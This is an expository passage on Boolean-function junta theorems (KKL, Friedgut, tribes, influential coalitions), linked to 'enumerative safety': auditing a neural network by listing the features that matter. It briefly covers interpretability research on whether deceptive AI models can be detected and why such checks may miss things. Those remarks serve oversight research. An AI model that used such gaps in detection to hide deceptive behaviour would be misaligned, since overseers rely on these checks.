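# Junta theorems for Boolean functions of low total influence, and what they imply for listing a neural network's relevant features

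## What are influence and juntas, and why ask about them for a neural network?

A Boolean function takes two-valued inputs and returns a two-valued output. Logic gates compute Boolean functions, and so does any rule that picks the winner of a two-candidate election from the ballots. A junta is a Boolean function that depends on only a few of its inputs. The name comes from politics, where a junta is a small group that decides for everybody. The junta theorems belong to the analysis of Boolean functions, a field between combinatorics and theoretical computer science. Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved the first of these theorems in 1988, and Ehud Friedgut and Jean Bourgain proved later ones in 1998 and 2002. Roughly, the theorems assume that a function's output is stable under small changes to its input, and conclude that some inputs matter far more than the average one, or that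 a junta agrees with the function almost everywhere.

This would appeal to anyone who has to vouch for a neural network. Imagine that researchers have broken a network's internal activity down into a million features. A feature is a quantity that the network computes on the way to its output and that people can interpret as one thing, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. If we simplify each feature to active or inactive, then a yes-or-no behaviour, such as whether the network gives out instructions for a weapon, is a Boolean function of a million variables. Nobody can test all 2^1,000,000 settings. But if the behaviour depended on only 20 known features, an auditor could check it completely by testing the 1,048,576 settings of those 20. Could one check a network's safety by listing the few features that matter?

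### The hope of enumerative safety

Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed something close to this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and they thought the most promising tool was the ability to identify and enumerate all of the model's features. A statement about every feature would come close to covering everything the model can do, including dangers nobody had thought to look for. The obstacle was superposition, their hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and letting the features overlap. Superposition means one can't list the features by going through the neurons, as one otherwise could, and first has to find out what the features are.

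Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, returned to the idea a year later in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Olah pointed out that safety claims such as "a model will never lie" cover all inputs, while machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution. A complete set of features might give us something to enumerate, and in that sense cover all of the model's behaviour. Olah called this "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working. The phrase "enumerative safety" seems to have come from Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and is credited with it in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) already treats it as the accepted name for the approach in *Toy Models*.

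Researchers have been able to build part of the catalogue. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few items from a very long list, called a dictionary. One of their dictionaries had 34 million entries, and they suspected that orders of magnitude more features remained to be found. They thought that finding a feature related to deception proves little about safety, and that a satisfactory analysis would need the circuits the feature belongs to, meaning the connected groups of features that carry out a computation.

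That caution identifies the main weakness of this hope, and Elhage and colleagues had already raised it in a footnote. Any model that represents the world well should also represent bad behaviour, so we should expect to find a "deceptive behaviour" feature even in a perfectly honest model. We would like to show that no such feature takes part in certain circuits. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more critical. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the system may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a dangerous gun. The essay compares features to atoms, whose individual danger is a poor guide to the danger of the molecules they form. Its best example is situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, which would probably draw on features for the date, the place and the user's needs. Each of these features is harmless, and removing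 them would make the model worse at its job.

A longer list of features does not obviously help. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, a 2024 essay by a member of the DeepMind team writing in a personal capacity, describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with too many entries may instead list nine features, one for every combination, which is a worse account of what the model does. Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025) compares having a list of features to knowing the ingredients of a cake without the recipe.

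By 2025 some prominent interpretability researchers had given up on guarantees of this sort. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) stressed how hard it is to prove a negative, asking "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. A reply under the essay added that even 99.9% might leave a long tail of heuristics, and that nobody knows what may emerge from combining many parts that each make sense. In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress with proxy tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda argued for dropping complete understanding as the goal.

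These are judgements about what is tractable, made by people who have tried. They leave open how bad the interactions among features are, which is partly a mathematical question. A million features form about 500 billion pairs and 1.7 × 10^17 triples, too many to inspect one by one. We also can't discard features just because they look irrelevant by themselves. Suppose a behaviour occurs when exactly one of two features is active, and each feature is independently active half the time. If we know the state of only one feature, the behaviour still has a 50% chance of occurring. Ranking features by their correlation with the behaviour would therefore lead us to discard both, even though together they fully determine it. A useful measure of relevance has to capture the effect a variable has in combination with others, as influence does.

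### Influence, total influence and juntas

From here on, f is a function from {-1,1}^n to {-1,1}, where 1 means "active" or "yes" and -1 means "inactive" or "no". The input x is uniformly random, so each of the n variables is an independent fair coin flip. The classical theorems use this distribution, although most real features are inactive nearly all the time, which is far from uniform.

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a set of lecture notes, call variable i pivotal at an input x if flipping x_i changes the output. The influence of variable i is the probability that it is pivotal:

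Inf_i(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with its i-th entry flipped)].

In the two-feature example, flipping either feature always changes the output, so both have influence 1, the largest possible value. A variable has influence 0 only if flipping it never changes the output of f.

The total influence I(f) is the sum of the n influences. It is also called average sensitivity, because it equals the average, over random inputs, of the number of single-variable flips that change the output. The two quantities are equal because counting pivotal variables input by input gives the same total as counting them variable by variable. Geometrically, the 2^n inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two corners that differ in one variable, and I(f) is n times the fraction of edges whose two ends have different outputs.

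Some papers define influence by redrawing the variable instead of flipping it. The resampling influence of variable i is the probability that the output changes when we redraw x_i from its own distribution. A redrawn fair bit differs from the old one half the time, so for fair bits the resampling influence is Inf_i(f)/2. If each variable is independently active with probability p, the old and new values differ with probability 2p(1-p). Whether i is pivotal depends only on the other variables, so the resampling influence is 2p(1-p) times the probability that i is pivotal. This factor is about 0.002 for a feature that is active on one input in a thousand, so a theorem stated for one definition can look very wrong when read with the other.

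A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its n variables. The interesting case is when k stays fixed as n grows. Exact dependence is fragile, so the theorems use an approximate version. Two functions f and g are ε-close if they disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, measured under the input distribution. Measuring closeness this way matters for safety, because if a network misbehaves on one input in a thousand, the function that marks whether it misbehaves is 0.001-close to the constant function "never misbehaves", which is a junta on no variables.

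### The Fourier expansion, with three voters

The proofs of the junta theorems rely on writing f as a polynomial. We can illustrate this with the majority function of three variables, Maj₃, which returns the value that at least two of its inputs have.

Start with a single input, say (1, 1, -1). The product

(1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 - x₃)/2

equals 1 at that input and 0 at the seven others. Build such a product for each of the eight inputs, multiply each by the value of Maj₃ there, and add them up. The sum agrees with Maj₃ everywhere. On multiplying out, no variable appears squared, so the result is a combination of eight terms: a constant, the three variables, the three products of two variables, and x₁x₂x₃. The coefficient of each term turns out to be the average, over the eight inputs, of Maj₃ times that term. The table works this out for one term of each size.

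| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Maj₃ | Maj₃ · x₁ | Maj₃ · x₁x₂ | Maj₃ · x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, -1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| 1, -1, 1 | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| -1, 1, 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| 1, -1, -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 | -1 |
| -1, 1, -1 | -1 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| -1, -1, 1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |
| -1, -1, -1 | -1 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | -1/2 |

By symmetry x₂ and x₃ have the same coefficient as x₁, and all the pairs have coefficient 0. Therefore

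Maj₃(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ - ½x₁x₂x₃.

At (1, 1, -1), for instance, this gives ½ + ½ - ½ + ½ = 1, as it should.

The same construction works for every function on {-1,1}^n, real-valued ones included. For a set S of variables, write χ_S(x) for the product of the x_i with i in S; this is the parity of S, and for the empty set it is the constant 1. The Fourier expansion of f is

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x), with f̂(S) = E[f(x) χ_S(x)],

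where the sum runs over all 2^n sets S and E is the average over random inputs. The numbers f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients. There is only one such expansion, because the 2^n parities span a space of dimension 2^n and so form a basis of it.

Parities are convenient because they are orthogonal. Multiply χ_S by χ_T, and every variable that lies in both sets cancels, since x_i² = 1. What remains is the parity of the variables in just one of the two sets. A parity of at least one variable is 1 on half of all inputs and -1 on the other half, so it averages to 0. The average of χ_S χ_T is therefore 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise. Now square the expansion of f and take the average. All the cross terms vanish, and what is left is Parseval's identity:

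Σ_S f̂(S)² = E[f(x)²].

If f takes only the values ±1, the right-hand side is 1, so the squared coefficients add up to 1, like probabilities. The squared coefficient of a set is called the weight of f on that set. Maj₃ has a quarter of its weight on each single variable and a quarter on the triple. The behaviour that needs exactly one of two features is -x₁x₂. All its weight is on the pair, which is why neither feature alone showed any correlation with it.

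The average of f is f̂(∅), so the variance of f is the total weight on non-empty sets. If f and g both take values ±1, then f(x)g(x) is 1 where they agree and -1 where they disagree, so E[f(x)g(x)] = 1 - 2δ, where δ is the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. We can therefore measure how close f is to a junta g by their correlation, E[f(x)g(x)], which we can compute from their coefficients.

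### Influence in terms of the coefficients

To get from coefficients to influence, O'Donnell and Tan use a discrete derivative. Let D_i f(x) be half the difference between the value of f with x_i set to 1 and its value with x_i set to -1. For a function with values ±1, this is 1 or -1 where variable i is pivotal and 0 elsewhere. Its square is then 1 at the pivotal inputs and 0 at the rest, so

Inf_i(f) = E[(D_i f(x))²].

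Next apply D_i to the Fourier expansion one term at a time. A parity that does not contain x_i is unaffected by the change, and its derivative is 0. A parity that does contain x_i loses that factor and keeps the others. So D_i f has an expansion of its own, with the coefficient f̂(S) on the set S without i, for each S that contains i. Parseval's identity for D_i f gives

Inf_i(f) = Σ f̂(S)², summed over all sets S that contain i.

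A variable's influence is the total weight of the sets that contain it, including its interactions with other variables. In Maj₃, the first variable belongs to {1} and {1, 2, 3}, each with weight ¼, so its influence is ½. Counting directly gives the same value, since the first voter is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens half the time.

Add these formulas over all i. A set S of size |S| appears once for each of its members, so

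I(f) = Σ_S |S| f̂(S)².

Total influence is the average size of the sets in the expansion, weighted by the squared coefficients. For Maj₃ it is ¾ · 1 + ¼ · 3 = 1.5. If a behaviour has total influence 10, the terms of its expansion involve 10 variables on average, and by Markov's inequality at most a tenth of the weight is on sets of 100 or more. Low total influence therefore limits high-order interaction among variables. Whether trained networks have low total influence is an empirical question.

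The Poincaré inequality is now a matter of comparing two sums. The variance of f counts the weight of every non-empty set once. Total influence counts the same weight |S| times, and |S| is at least 1. So

Var(f) ≤ I(f).

If f equals 1 with probability p, its variance is 4p(1-p). By the Poincaré inequality, a behaviour that occurs on half of all inputs therefore has total influence at least 1, with equality only when f is a single variable or its negation. The inequality is weak for rare behaviours. O'Donnell and Tan give a better bound, I(f) ≥ 2α log₂(1/α), where α is the probability of the rarer output. For a behaviour that occurs exactly when ten particular features are all active, which happens on one input in 1,024, the Poincaré inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.004. The sharper bound gives 0.0195, which is the true value. A small total influence may therefore reflect only that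 the behaviour is rare.

### Three functions of a million variables

How large is a large total influence? Let n = 1,000,000 and compare three functions.

The first is f(x) = x₁, which O'Donnell and Tan call a dictator. The variable x₁ has influence 1 and the others have influence 0, so the total influence is 1.

Parity, the product of all the variables, is the opposite extreme. Flipping any variable changes the output at every input, so each variable has influence 1 and the total is 1,000,000. If a list omits even one variable, a function g of the listed variables predicts parity no better than a coin toss. To see why, pair each input with the one that differs from it only in the omitted variable. Parity changes within each pair and g does not, so g is right on exactly one of the two inputs.

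Majority lies in between. A voter is pivotal only when the others split evenly (or, with an even number of voters, as nearly evenly as they can). By Stirling's approximation, this has probability about √(2/(πn)), or one in 1,253 for a million voters. The total influence is therefore about √(2n/π), or 798, whatever rule breaks the ties. This is the largest total influence a monotone function can have, where f is monotone if switching a variable from -1 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to -1. For a monotone function, Inf_i(f) equals f̂({i}), so the total influence is the average of f(x)(x₁ + … + x_n). That cannot exceed the average of |x₁ + … + x_n|, which majority attains. So if activating a feature could only make a behaviour more likely, the total influence would be at most 798 out of a possible million.

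Even so, a total influence of 798 is far too high for a short list of variables to predict the majority reliably. Given the values of k of the n variables, the best guess at the overall majority is the majority of those k. For large k and n, both vote totals are close to Gaussian, with correlation √(k/n). The chance of a wrong guess is then about arccos(√(k/n))/π, by Sheppard's formula, which O'Donnell and Tan prove. With a million variables, a guess based on 1,000 of them is right about 51% of the time, and being right on 90% of inputs requires roughly 904,500 variables.

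| Function, n = 1,000,000 | Influence of each variable | Total influence | Variables needed to agree on 90% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single variable x₁ | 1 for x₁, 0 for the others | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | about 0.0008 | about 798 | about 904,500 |
| Parity | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

### From a short list to low influence, and back

A k-junta, a function that depends on at most k variables, has total influence at most k, because each of those variables has influence at most 1 and all others have influence 0. The parity of k variables attains this bound.

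An auditor would want the converse to hold, so that low total influence guaranteed a short list of relevant variables. One can estimate total influence without knowing which variables matter, by sampling inputs, flipping random variables and counting how often the output changes. With that guarantee, an auditor who got a low estimate would know that a short list exists before trying to find it.

The converse is false if taken literally. The function that returns 1 only when all million variables equal 1 depends on every one of them, yet its total influence is 1,000,000 divided by 2^999,999. But it differs from a constant at just one input, so it is not a counterexample if we allow a small error. The sensible question is therefore whether, for a given error ε, every function f with total influence at most K is ε-close to a junta whose size depends only on K and ε, not on n.

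Nothing so far shows that the answer is yes. By the Poincaré inequality, a behaviour that occurs on half of all inputs has total influence at least 1, but the inequality doesn't restrict how that influence is divided among the variables. It doesn't rule out a behaviour with total influence 10 to which each of a million features contributes 0.00001, and then there would be no reason to list any feature ahead of another.

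## Why must some variable have more than an average share of influence?

Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial encountered this question in 1985 while studying how a group can produce a fair random bit when some members cheat. Each of the n members contributes one bit, and a fixed rule turns these bits into an outcome. A good rule gives no member much influence. In every rule they examined, at least one member had an influence of order (log n)/n or more. They conjectured that this holds for every balanced rule, meaning one that returns each output on half of all inputs. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved the conjecture in 1988 in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*.

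### Two forms of the theorem

The KKL theorem takes its name from the initials of its three authors. There is a constant c > 0 such that every function f from {-1,1}^n to {-1,1} has a variable i with

Inf_i(f) ≥ c · Var(f) · (log n)/n.

Averaging alone only shows that the largest influence is at least Var(f)/n, since the n influences add up to at least Var(f) by the Poincaré inequality. Kahn and colleagues mention two earlier improvements that only raised the constant in front of 1/n. The variance has to appear in the bound because all the influences of a nearly constant function can be tiny, as Garban and Steif (2011) note in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*.

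The theorem doesn't imply that one variable stands out from the rest. All n influences may be equal, but then the total influence must be at least c · Var(f) · log n. A balanced function can therefore avoid having an influential variable only by having a larger total. The other form of the theorem makes this trade-off explicit. If f is balanced and no influence exceeds α, then

I(f) ≥ c' · log(1/α)

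for another constant c'. *Approximability and proof complexity* (2012) has a version with explicit numbers: if α is at most 1/9, then I(f) ≥ ½ · log₉(9/α) · Var(f).

An auditor who knows that a balanced behaviour has total influence at most K can conclude that at least one variable has influence above some threshold, which depends on K but not on the number of variables.

### Noise and hypercontractivity

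The proof uses the effect of random noise on a function. For a real-valued function g and a number ρ between 0 and 1, the noise operator T_ρ replaces g(x) by the average of g(y), where y is a noisy copy of x. Each y_i equals x_i with probability ρ and is otherwise a new fair coin flip, so for a given x its average is ρx_i. Since the coordinates of y are independent, the average of the parity χ_S(y) is ρ^|S| χ_S(x). Noise therefore multiplies each Fourier coefficient ĝ(S) by ρ^|S|. When ρ = 1/3, each variable is flipped with probability 1/3. The coefficient of a single variable is then multiplied by 1/3, and that of a parity of ten variables by 1/59,049.

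To say how much smoother the function has become, we need norms. For p ≥ 1, let

‖g‖_p = E[|g(x)|^p]^(1/p).

A larger p gives more weight to rare, large values, so ‖g‖_p never decreases as p grows. If g is zero except for a few tall spikes, ‖g‖_2 is much larger than ‖g‖_{4/3}. Hypercontractivity means that the right amount of noise more than closes this gap:

‖T_{1/√3} g‖_2 ≤ ‖g‖_{4/3} for every g.

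By Parseval's identity, the square of the left-hand side is Σ_S (1/3)^|S| ĝ(S)². This is also the average of g(x)g(y) when y is a noisy copy of x with ρ = 1/3.

Suppose g is 1 when ten particular features are all active and 0 otherwise, so g is 1 on one input in 1,024. If we start from such an input and flip each feature independently with probability 1/3, all ten features are still active with probability (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. To get the bound from hypercontractivity, we use the fact that g takes only the values 0 and 1, so |g|^{4/3} = g and ‖g‖²_{4/3} = (1/1,024)^{3/2}. Dividing by 1/1,024, the chance of starting at such an input, gives √(1/1,024), or 3.1%, which is less than twice the exact probability. The same bound holds for any set containing one input in 1,024. For a set containing one input in a million, the chance of still being inside after the noise is at most one in a thousand.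 Bun (2022) calls this property small-set expansion in *Hypercontractivity Continued*.

The inequality has a short proof by induction on the number of variables. Write T for T_{1/√3}. The main step is to show that E[(Tg)⁴] ≤ E[g²]². Split g into a + x_n b, where a and b do not involve x_n. Then Tg = Ta + x_n Tb/√3. Raise this to the fourth power and average over x_n, which removes the odd powers of x_n:

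E[(Tg)⁴] = E[(Ta)⁴] + 2E[(Ta)²(Tb)²] + E[(Tb)⁴]/9.

Since a and b have one variable fewer, we may assume the inequality for both of them. Together with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the middle term, this bounds the right-hand side by E[a²]² + 2E[a²]E[b²] + E[b²]²/9. That is at most (E[a²] + E[b²])², which equals E[g²]². To get from here to the 4/3-norm, use Hölder's inequality:

‖Tg‖_2² = E[g · TTg] ≤ ‖g‖_{4/3} · ‖TTg‖_4 ≤ ‖g‖_{4/3} · ‖Tg‖_2.

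Dividing by ‖Tg‖_2 gives the result.

Kahn and colleagues took their version of the inequality from William Beckner's work in harmonic analysis, a subject that then had little contact with combinatorics. In *KKL's influence on me*, Friedgut credits this borrowing with shaping the whole study of Boolean functions.

### The proof of the theorem

Let f be balanced, and let α be its largest influence. Following Bun, we apply the inequality to the derivative D_i f. By the Fourier expansion of D_i f, the squared left-hand side is the sum of (1/3)^(|S|-1) f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i.

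For the right-hand side, recall that D_i f takes only the values -1, 0 and 1, and is non-zero exactly where variable i is pivotal. So |D_i f|^{4/3} is 1 at the pivotal inputs and 0 elsewhere, and its average is Inf_i(f). The squared 4/3-norm is this average raised to the power 3/2. Therefore

Σ (1/3)^(|S|-1) f̂(S)² ≤ Inf_i(f)^{3/2}, summed over all sets S that contain i.

Without the factors of 1/3, the left-hand side would be Inf_i(f). If a variable has influence 0.0001, the right-hand side is 0.000001, so noise must remove at least 99% of the influence. Noise removes less of the influence that comes from small sets, so a variable with this little influence must get most of it from high-order interactions. A short calculation shows that at least 73% comes from sets of five or more variables.

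This step needs a two-valued output. It fails for the real-valued function (x₁ + … + x_n)/√n, if the influence of a variable is defined as the average of (D_i f)², as O'Donnell and Tan do for real-valued functions. The variance is 1 and every influence is 1/n, so no variable exceeds the average, and the total is only 1, with no logarithmic factor. Each derivative is the constant 1/√n, which noise does not change. Its squared 4/3-norm is 1/n, whereas a two-valued function with the same influences would give the much smaller 1/n^{3/2}. Biswal (2011), in *Hypercontractivity and its Applications*, presents a different proof, due to Raphaël Rossignol, that also needs a two-valued output. It works for any real-valued function until it replaces the average of |D_i f| with the average of (D_i f)².

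Now add up the inequality over all i, which brings in a factor |S| as it did for total influence:

Σ_S |S| (1/3)^(|S|-1) f̂(S)² ≤ Σ_i Inf_i(f)^{3/2} ≤ √α · I(f).

The sum on the left of this inequality is the total influence, I(f) = Σ_S |S| f̂(S)², with large sets heavily discounted, and it is at most √α times the undiscounted total. If α is small, most of the total influence must come from large sets. Total influence is also the average size of the sets, weighted by f̂(S)², so weight on large sets makes it large.

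Jensen's inequality turns this into numbers. Because f is balanced, the squared coefficients of the non-empty sets add up to 1, and we can treat them as probabilities under which the average of |S| is I(f). The function (1/3)^s is convex in s, so the average of (1/3)^|S| is at least (1/3)^I(f). Since |S| is at least 1, the left-hand sum is at least 3 · (1/3)^I(f). Putting the two bounds together and solving for α gives

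α ≥ 9^(1-I(f)) / I(f)².

If I(f) = 1, this gives α ≥ 1, which is correct because a balanced function with total influence 1 is a single variable or its negation. The guarantee weakens quickly as total influence grows. A total influence of 3 guarantees a variable with influence at least 0.0014, and a total influence of 5 guarantees only 0.000006.

Both forms of the theorem follow. Since I(f) is less than 3^I(f), rearranging gives I(f) ≥ ½ · log₉(9/α), the explicit bound for balanced functions. For the bound in terms of n, if I(f) is at least (log₂ n)/8, then the average influence, and therefore the largest, is at least (log₂ n)/(8n). If I(f) is smaller, then 9^I(f) is less than n^0.4, so α is at least of order 1/(n^0.4 (log n)²), which is far more than (log n)/n for large n. When f is not balanced, the weights of the non-empty sets add up to Var(f) instead of 1, which is why the theorem includes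 the variance.

With n = 1,000,000, the lower bound on the largest influence that comes from averaging rises with the total influence I(f), while the bound from the proof falls. The two bounds are equal when I(f) is about 5.07. So every balanced function of a million variables has a variable with influence at least 0.000005, five times what the Poincaré inequality gives.

### The tribes function

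No proof can improve on the logarithm, because Ben-Or and Linial had already found a function that rules this out. Their tribes function divides the variables into blocks of equal size, called tribes, and returns "yes" if every variable in at least one block is active, so it is an OR of ANDs on separate blocks.

Take 1,024 blocks of 10 variables, so n = 10,240. A given block is fully active with probability 1/1,024. The chance that no block is fully active is (1,023/1,024)^1,024, or about 0.37, so the function returns "yes" on 63% of inputs and is roughly balanced. A variable is pivotal when the nine others in its block are active and none of the other 1,023 blocks is fully active. This has probability

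(1/2)^9 · (1,023/1,024)^1,023 ≈ 0.00072,

and the total influence is 10,240 times that, about 7.4.

For comparison, averaging guarantees that some variable of a function with this variance has an influence of at least 0.00009, and each voter in a majority vote of the same size has an influence of 0.0079. Tribes is much closer to the minimum than majority is. Its influences equal 0.86 · Var(f) · (ln n)/n, so the KKL theorem is tight up to a constant. The same holds for larger n if the block length grows slightly more slowly than log₂ n.

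The constants in the proofs are not the best possible. For these 10,240 variables, the explicit bound in *Approximability and proof complexity* shows that the total influence is at least 2.0, while the true value is 7.4. In *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences*, Falik and Samorodnitsky obtain a better constant by bounding the sum of the squared influences, as Kahn and colleagues had also done. Falik and Samorodnitsky show that this sum is at least e^(-2I(f)) for balanced functions, so for large n the largest influence is at least about ½ · (ln n)/n. The influences of a balanced tribes function are about (ln n)/n, so this lower bound is within a factor of about two of the best possible.

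Tribes also shows that a behaviour can have a total influence of about 10 spread evenly over a million features, each contributing about 0.00001. With 58,823 blocks of 17 features, or 999,991 features in all, the behaviour occurs on 36% of inputs, each feature has an influence of 0.0000097, and the total is 9.7. An auditor then has no reason to list one feature rather than another. The KKL theorem rules out such an even division only when there are far more features. For a balanced function with total influence 10, the inequality from the proof guarantees a variable with influence at least 2.6 × 10^-11, and equal shares fall below that only when there are more than about 390 billion variables.

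### Talagrand's inequality and other refinements

In the form with α, the KKL theorem treats every variable as if it were as influential as the top one. In the 1990s Michel Talagrand proved an inequality that gives each variable its own logarithm:

Σ_i Inf_i(f) / ln(e/Inf_i(f)) ≥ c · Var(f).

This inequality implies the KKL theorem. If some influence exceeds 1/√n, the theorem holds for large n, because 1/√n is then far more than (log n)/n. Otherwise, every denominator is at least ½ · ln n, so the total influence is at least (c/2) · Var(f) · ln n. Averaging over the n variables shows that some variable has influence at least (c/2) · Var(f) · (ln n)/n.

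Talagrand's inequality improves on the explicit KKL bound when influences are uneven, because one prominent variable has less effect on what it implies about the others. Suppose one variable has influence 0.1 and all others have at most one in a million. The explicit KKL bound has to use α = 0.1, so it gives a total influence of at least about 1.02 · Var(f), hardly better than the Poincaré inequality. In Talagrand's sum, the influential variable contributes only 0.1/3.3, or 0.03. The others must supply the rest of c · Var(f), and since each of their denominators is at least 14.8, their total influence must be at least 14.8 times that remainder.

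A different extension concerns variables that matter together. Przybyłowski (2024), in *KKL Theorem for the Influence of a Set of Variables*, defines the influence of a set of d variables as the total weight of the Fourier terms that contain all of them. Some set of d variables always has an influence of at least

(1/10) · W^{≥d}(f) · ((ln n)/n)^d,

where W^{≥d}(f) is the weight of f on sets of at least d variables. For d = 1 this is the KKL theorem again. For pairs among a million variables, the bound is about 2 × 10^-11 times W^{≥2}(f), roughly ten times what averaging over all pairs gives. Przybyłowski shows that the bound is tight up to a constant for each fixed d, using a version of tribes in which a variable can belong to several blocks. So even an interaction that must exist may be far too weak to find by testing pairs.

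Falik and Samorodnitsky prove these results without hypercontractivity, using instead an inequality about the edges of the cube, which they prove by induction on the number of variables. In *Isoperimetric Inequalities Made Simpler*, Eldan, Kindler and colleagues (2022) fix a random part of the input and look at the single-variable coefficients of the remaining function. This leads to a stronger inequality that implies KKL, though their proof still uses a hypercontractive estimate.

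### Coalitions that almost control the output

Ben-Or and Linial also considered coalitions, which are sets of variables whose values someone chooses after seeing all the others. Kahn and colleagues deduced from their theorem that a fairly small coalition can nearly always force a chosen output. In the current formulation, given in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026), for any balanced function, output and fixed error ε, some coalition of order n/log n variables can force that output with probability at least 1 - ε.

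For a monotone function, the coalition can be found by applying the KKL theorem repeatedly. To push towards "yes", each step sets the most influential variable to active, and the next step does the same with the function of the remaining variables. Each step raises the probability of "yes" by half the chosen variable's influence, because that variable was already active half the time. *Small Influential Coalitions in [0,1]^n via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) describes this procedure. Let q be the probability of "no". Once q is below ½, the variance is at least 2q, so each step reduces q by at least a fixed multiple of q · (log n)/n. It therefore takes on the order of (n/log n) · log(1/ε) steps to bring q below ε. For non-monotone functions, Kahn and colleagues use an earlier result of Ben-Or and Linial that every Boolean function has a monotone counterpart with the same balance, in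 which no coalition is more powerful than in the original.

The required coalition size depends on the function and the target output. In a majority vote of a million people, about 2,300 voters who vote together can secure their preferred outcome with 99% probability. In the tribes function with 1,024 blocks, the ten members of one block can force "yes" every time. Forcing "no" takes a much larger coalition. To succeed with 99% probability, it needs an inactive member in 1,014 of the 1,024 blocks, or about a tenth of all the variables. This example shows that n/log n is the right order when the target output is given in advance.

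Miklós Ajtai and Linial constructed a function that resists coalitions in both directions, up to a size of order n/(log n)². Whether some function can do better is still open, as *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) notes, and the answer lies somewhere between that and n/log n. (For inputs from a continuous range, the repeated argument breaks down, and Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved a weaker statement only in 2026.)

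A coalition of this kind is not the short list an auditor wants. Its size is of order n/log n, which means tens of thousands of features out of a million. More importantly, controlling an output by setting some variables is different from predicting it by reading them. Suppose we take one variable from each of 1,014 blocks of the tribes function. Somebody who can set these variables can almost guarantee a "no". If they can only observe the variables' random values, they learn that about half of the blocks can no longer be fully active, while each of the others is now twice as likely to be. These effects nearly cancel, so the estimated probability of "yes" typically moves by only about one percentage point from the original 63%.

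## Why is a function of low total influence close to a junta?

The KKL theorem guarantees one variable with more than an average share of influence, but it puts no limit on what the other variables do together. A behaviour could have one noticeable feature and a million weak ones that jointly settle most cases, and an auditor who listed only the noticeable feature would have learned very little. Friedgut (1998), in *Boolean Functions With Low Average Sensitivity Depend On Few Coordinates*, dealt with all the weak variables at once. The theorem is now known as Friedgut's junta theorem:

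For every function f from {-1,1}^n to {-1,1} and every ε between 0 and 1, f is ε-close to a junta on at most 2^(C · I(f)/ε) variables, where C is a constant that does not depend on f, n or ε.

If the total influence is at most K, the bound on the junta's size depends only on K and ε, not on the number of variables n. This is the approximate converse an auditor would want. The inputs must be fair bits, or at least have a fixed bias, because the statement fails for features that are active with probability close to 0, as *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (2026) notes.

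Among the sets containing half the corners of the n-dimensional cube, those that fix a single variable have the fewest edges leading out of them. In *KKL's influence on me*, Friedgut describes starting from this geometric fact and asking what happens when a set of the same size has c times the minimum number of edges leading out. The function that marks such a set has total influence c, and by the theorem a few variables approximately determine the set.

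### Weak variables taken together

Kelman, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *Theorems of KKL, Friedgut, and Talagrand via Random Restrictions and Log-Sobolev Inequality*, explain that the junta theorem adds to KKL by showing that all the variables below a certain influence together barely affect the output.

We can make "combined" precise with the Fourier expansion. Let J be a list of variables. Draw a random input x, then redraw every variable outside J at once to get a second input x'. A parity of variables in J has the same value at both inputs. Any other parity includes a redrawn variable, so its values at x and x' are uncorrelated. The average of f(x)f(x') is therefore the weight of f on subsets of J, and since the total weight is 1,

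Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x')] = ½ · (weight of f on sets not contained in J).

We call the weight in brackets the leftover weight. Friedgut constructs a short list of features whose leftover weight is at most ε. If we keep the listed features fixed and redraw all the others, however many there are, the output changes with probability at most ε/2.

This also gives a direct test of any proposed list. The best prediction from the listed variables is the majority rule, which returns, for each setting of those variables, the output that is more common when the rest are random. Suppose the less common output has probability p at some setting. The majority rule is then wrong with probability p, while two independent draws of the unlisted variables give different outputs with probability 2p(1-p), which lies between p and 2p. Averaged over all settings, the rate at which the output changes when the unlisted variables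 are redrawn is therefore between one and two times the error of the majority rule. So if an auditor redraws every feature outside a list of 20 and the output changes 1% of the time, the best rule based on those 20 features is wrong on between 0.5% and 1% of inputs. The test does not depend on the theorem, which guarantees that some list of bounded length will pass when total influence is low.

### Functions with no high-order interactions

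The proof is easier to follow after a simpler case, in which f has no Fourier terms of more than k variables. Such a function is exactly a junta, on at most k · 2^(k-1) variables, as O'Donnell (2021) proves in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*.

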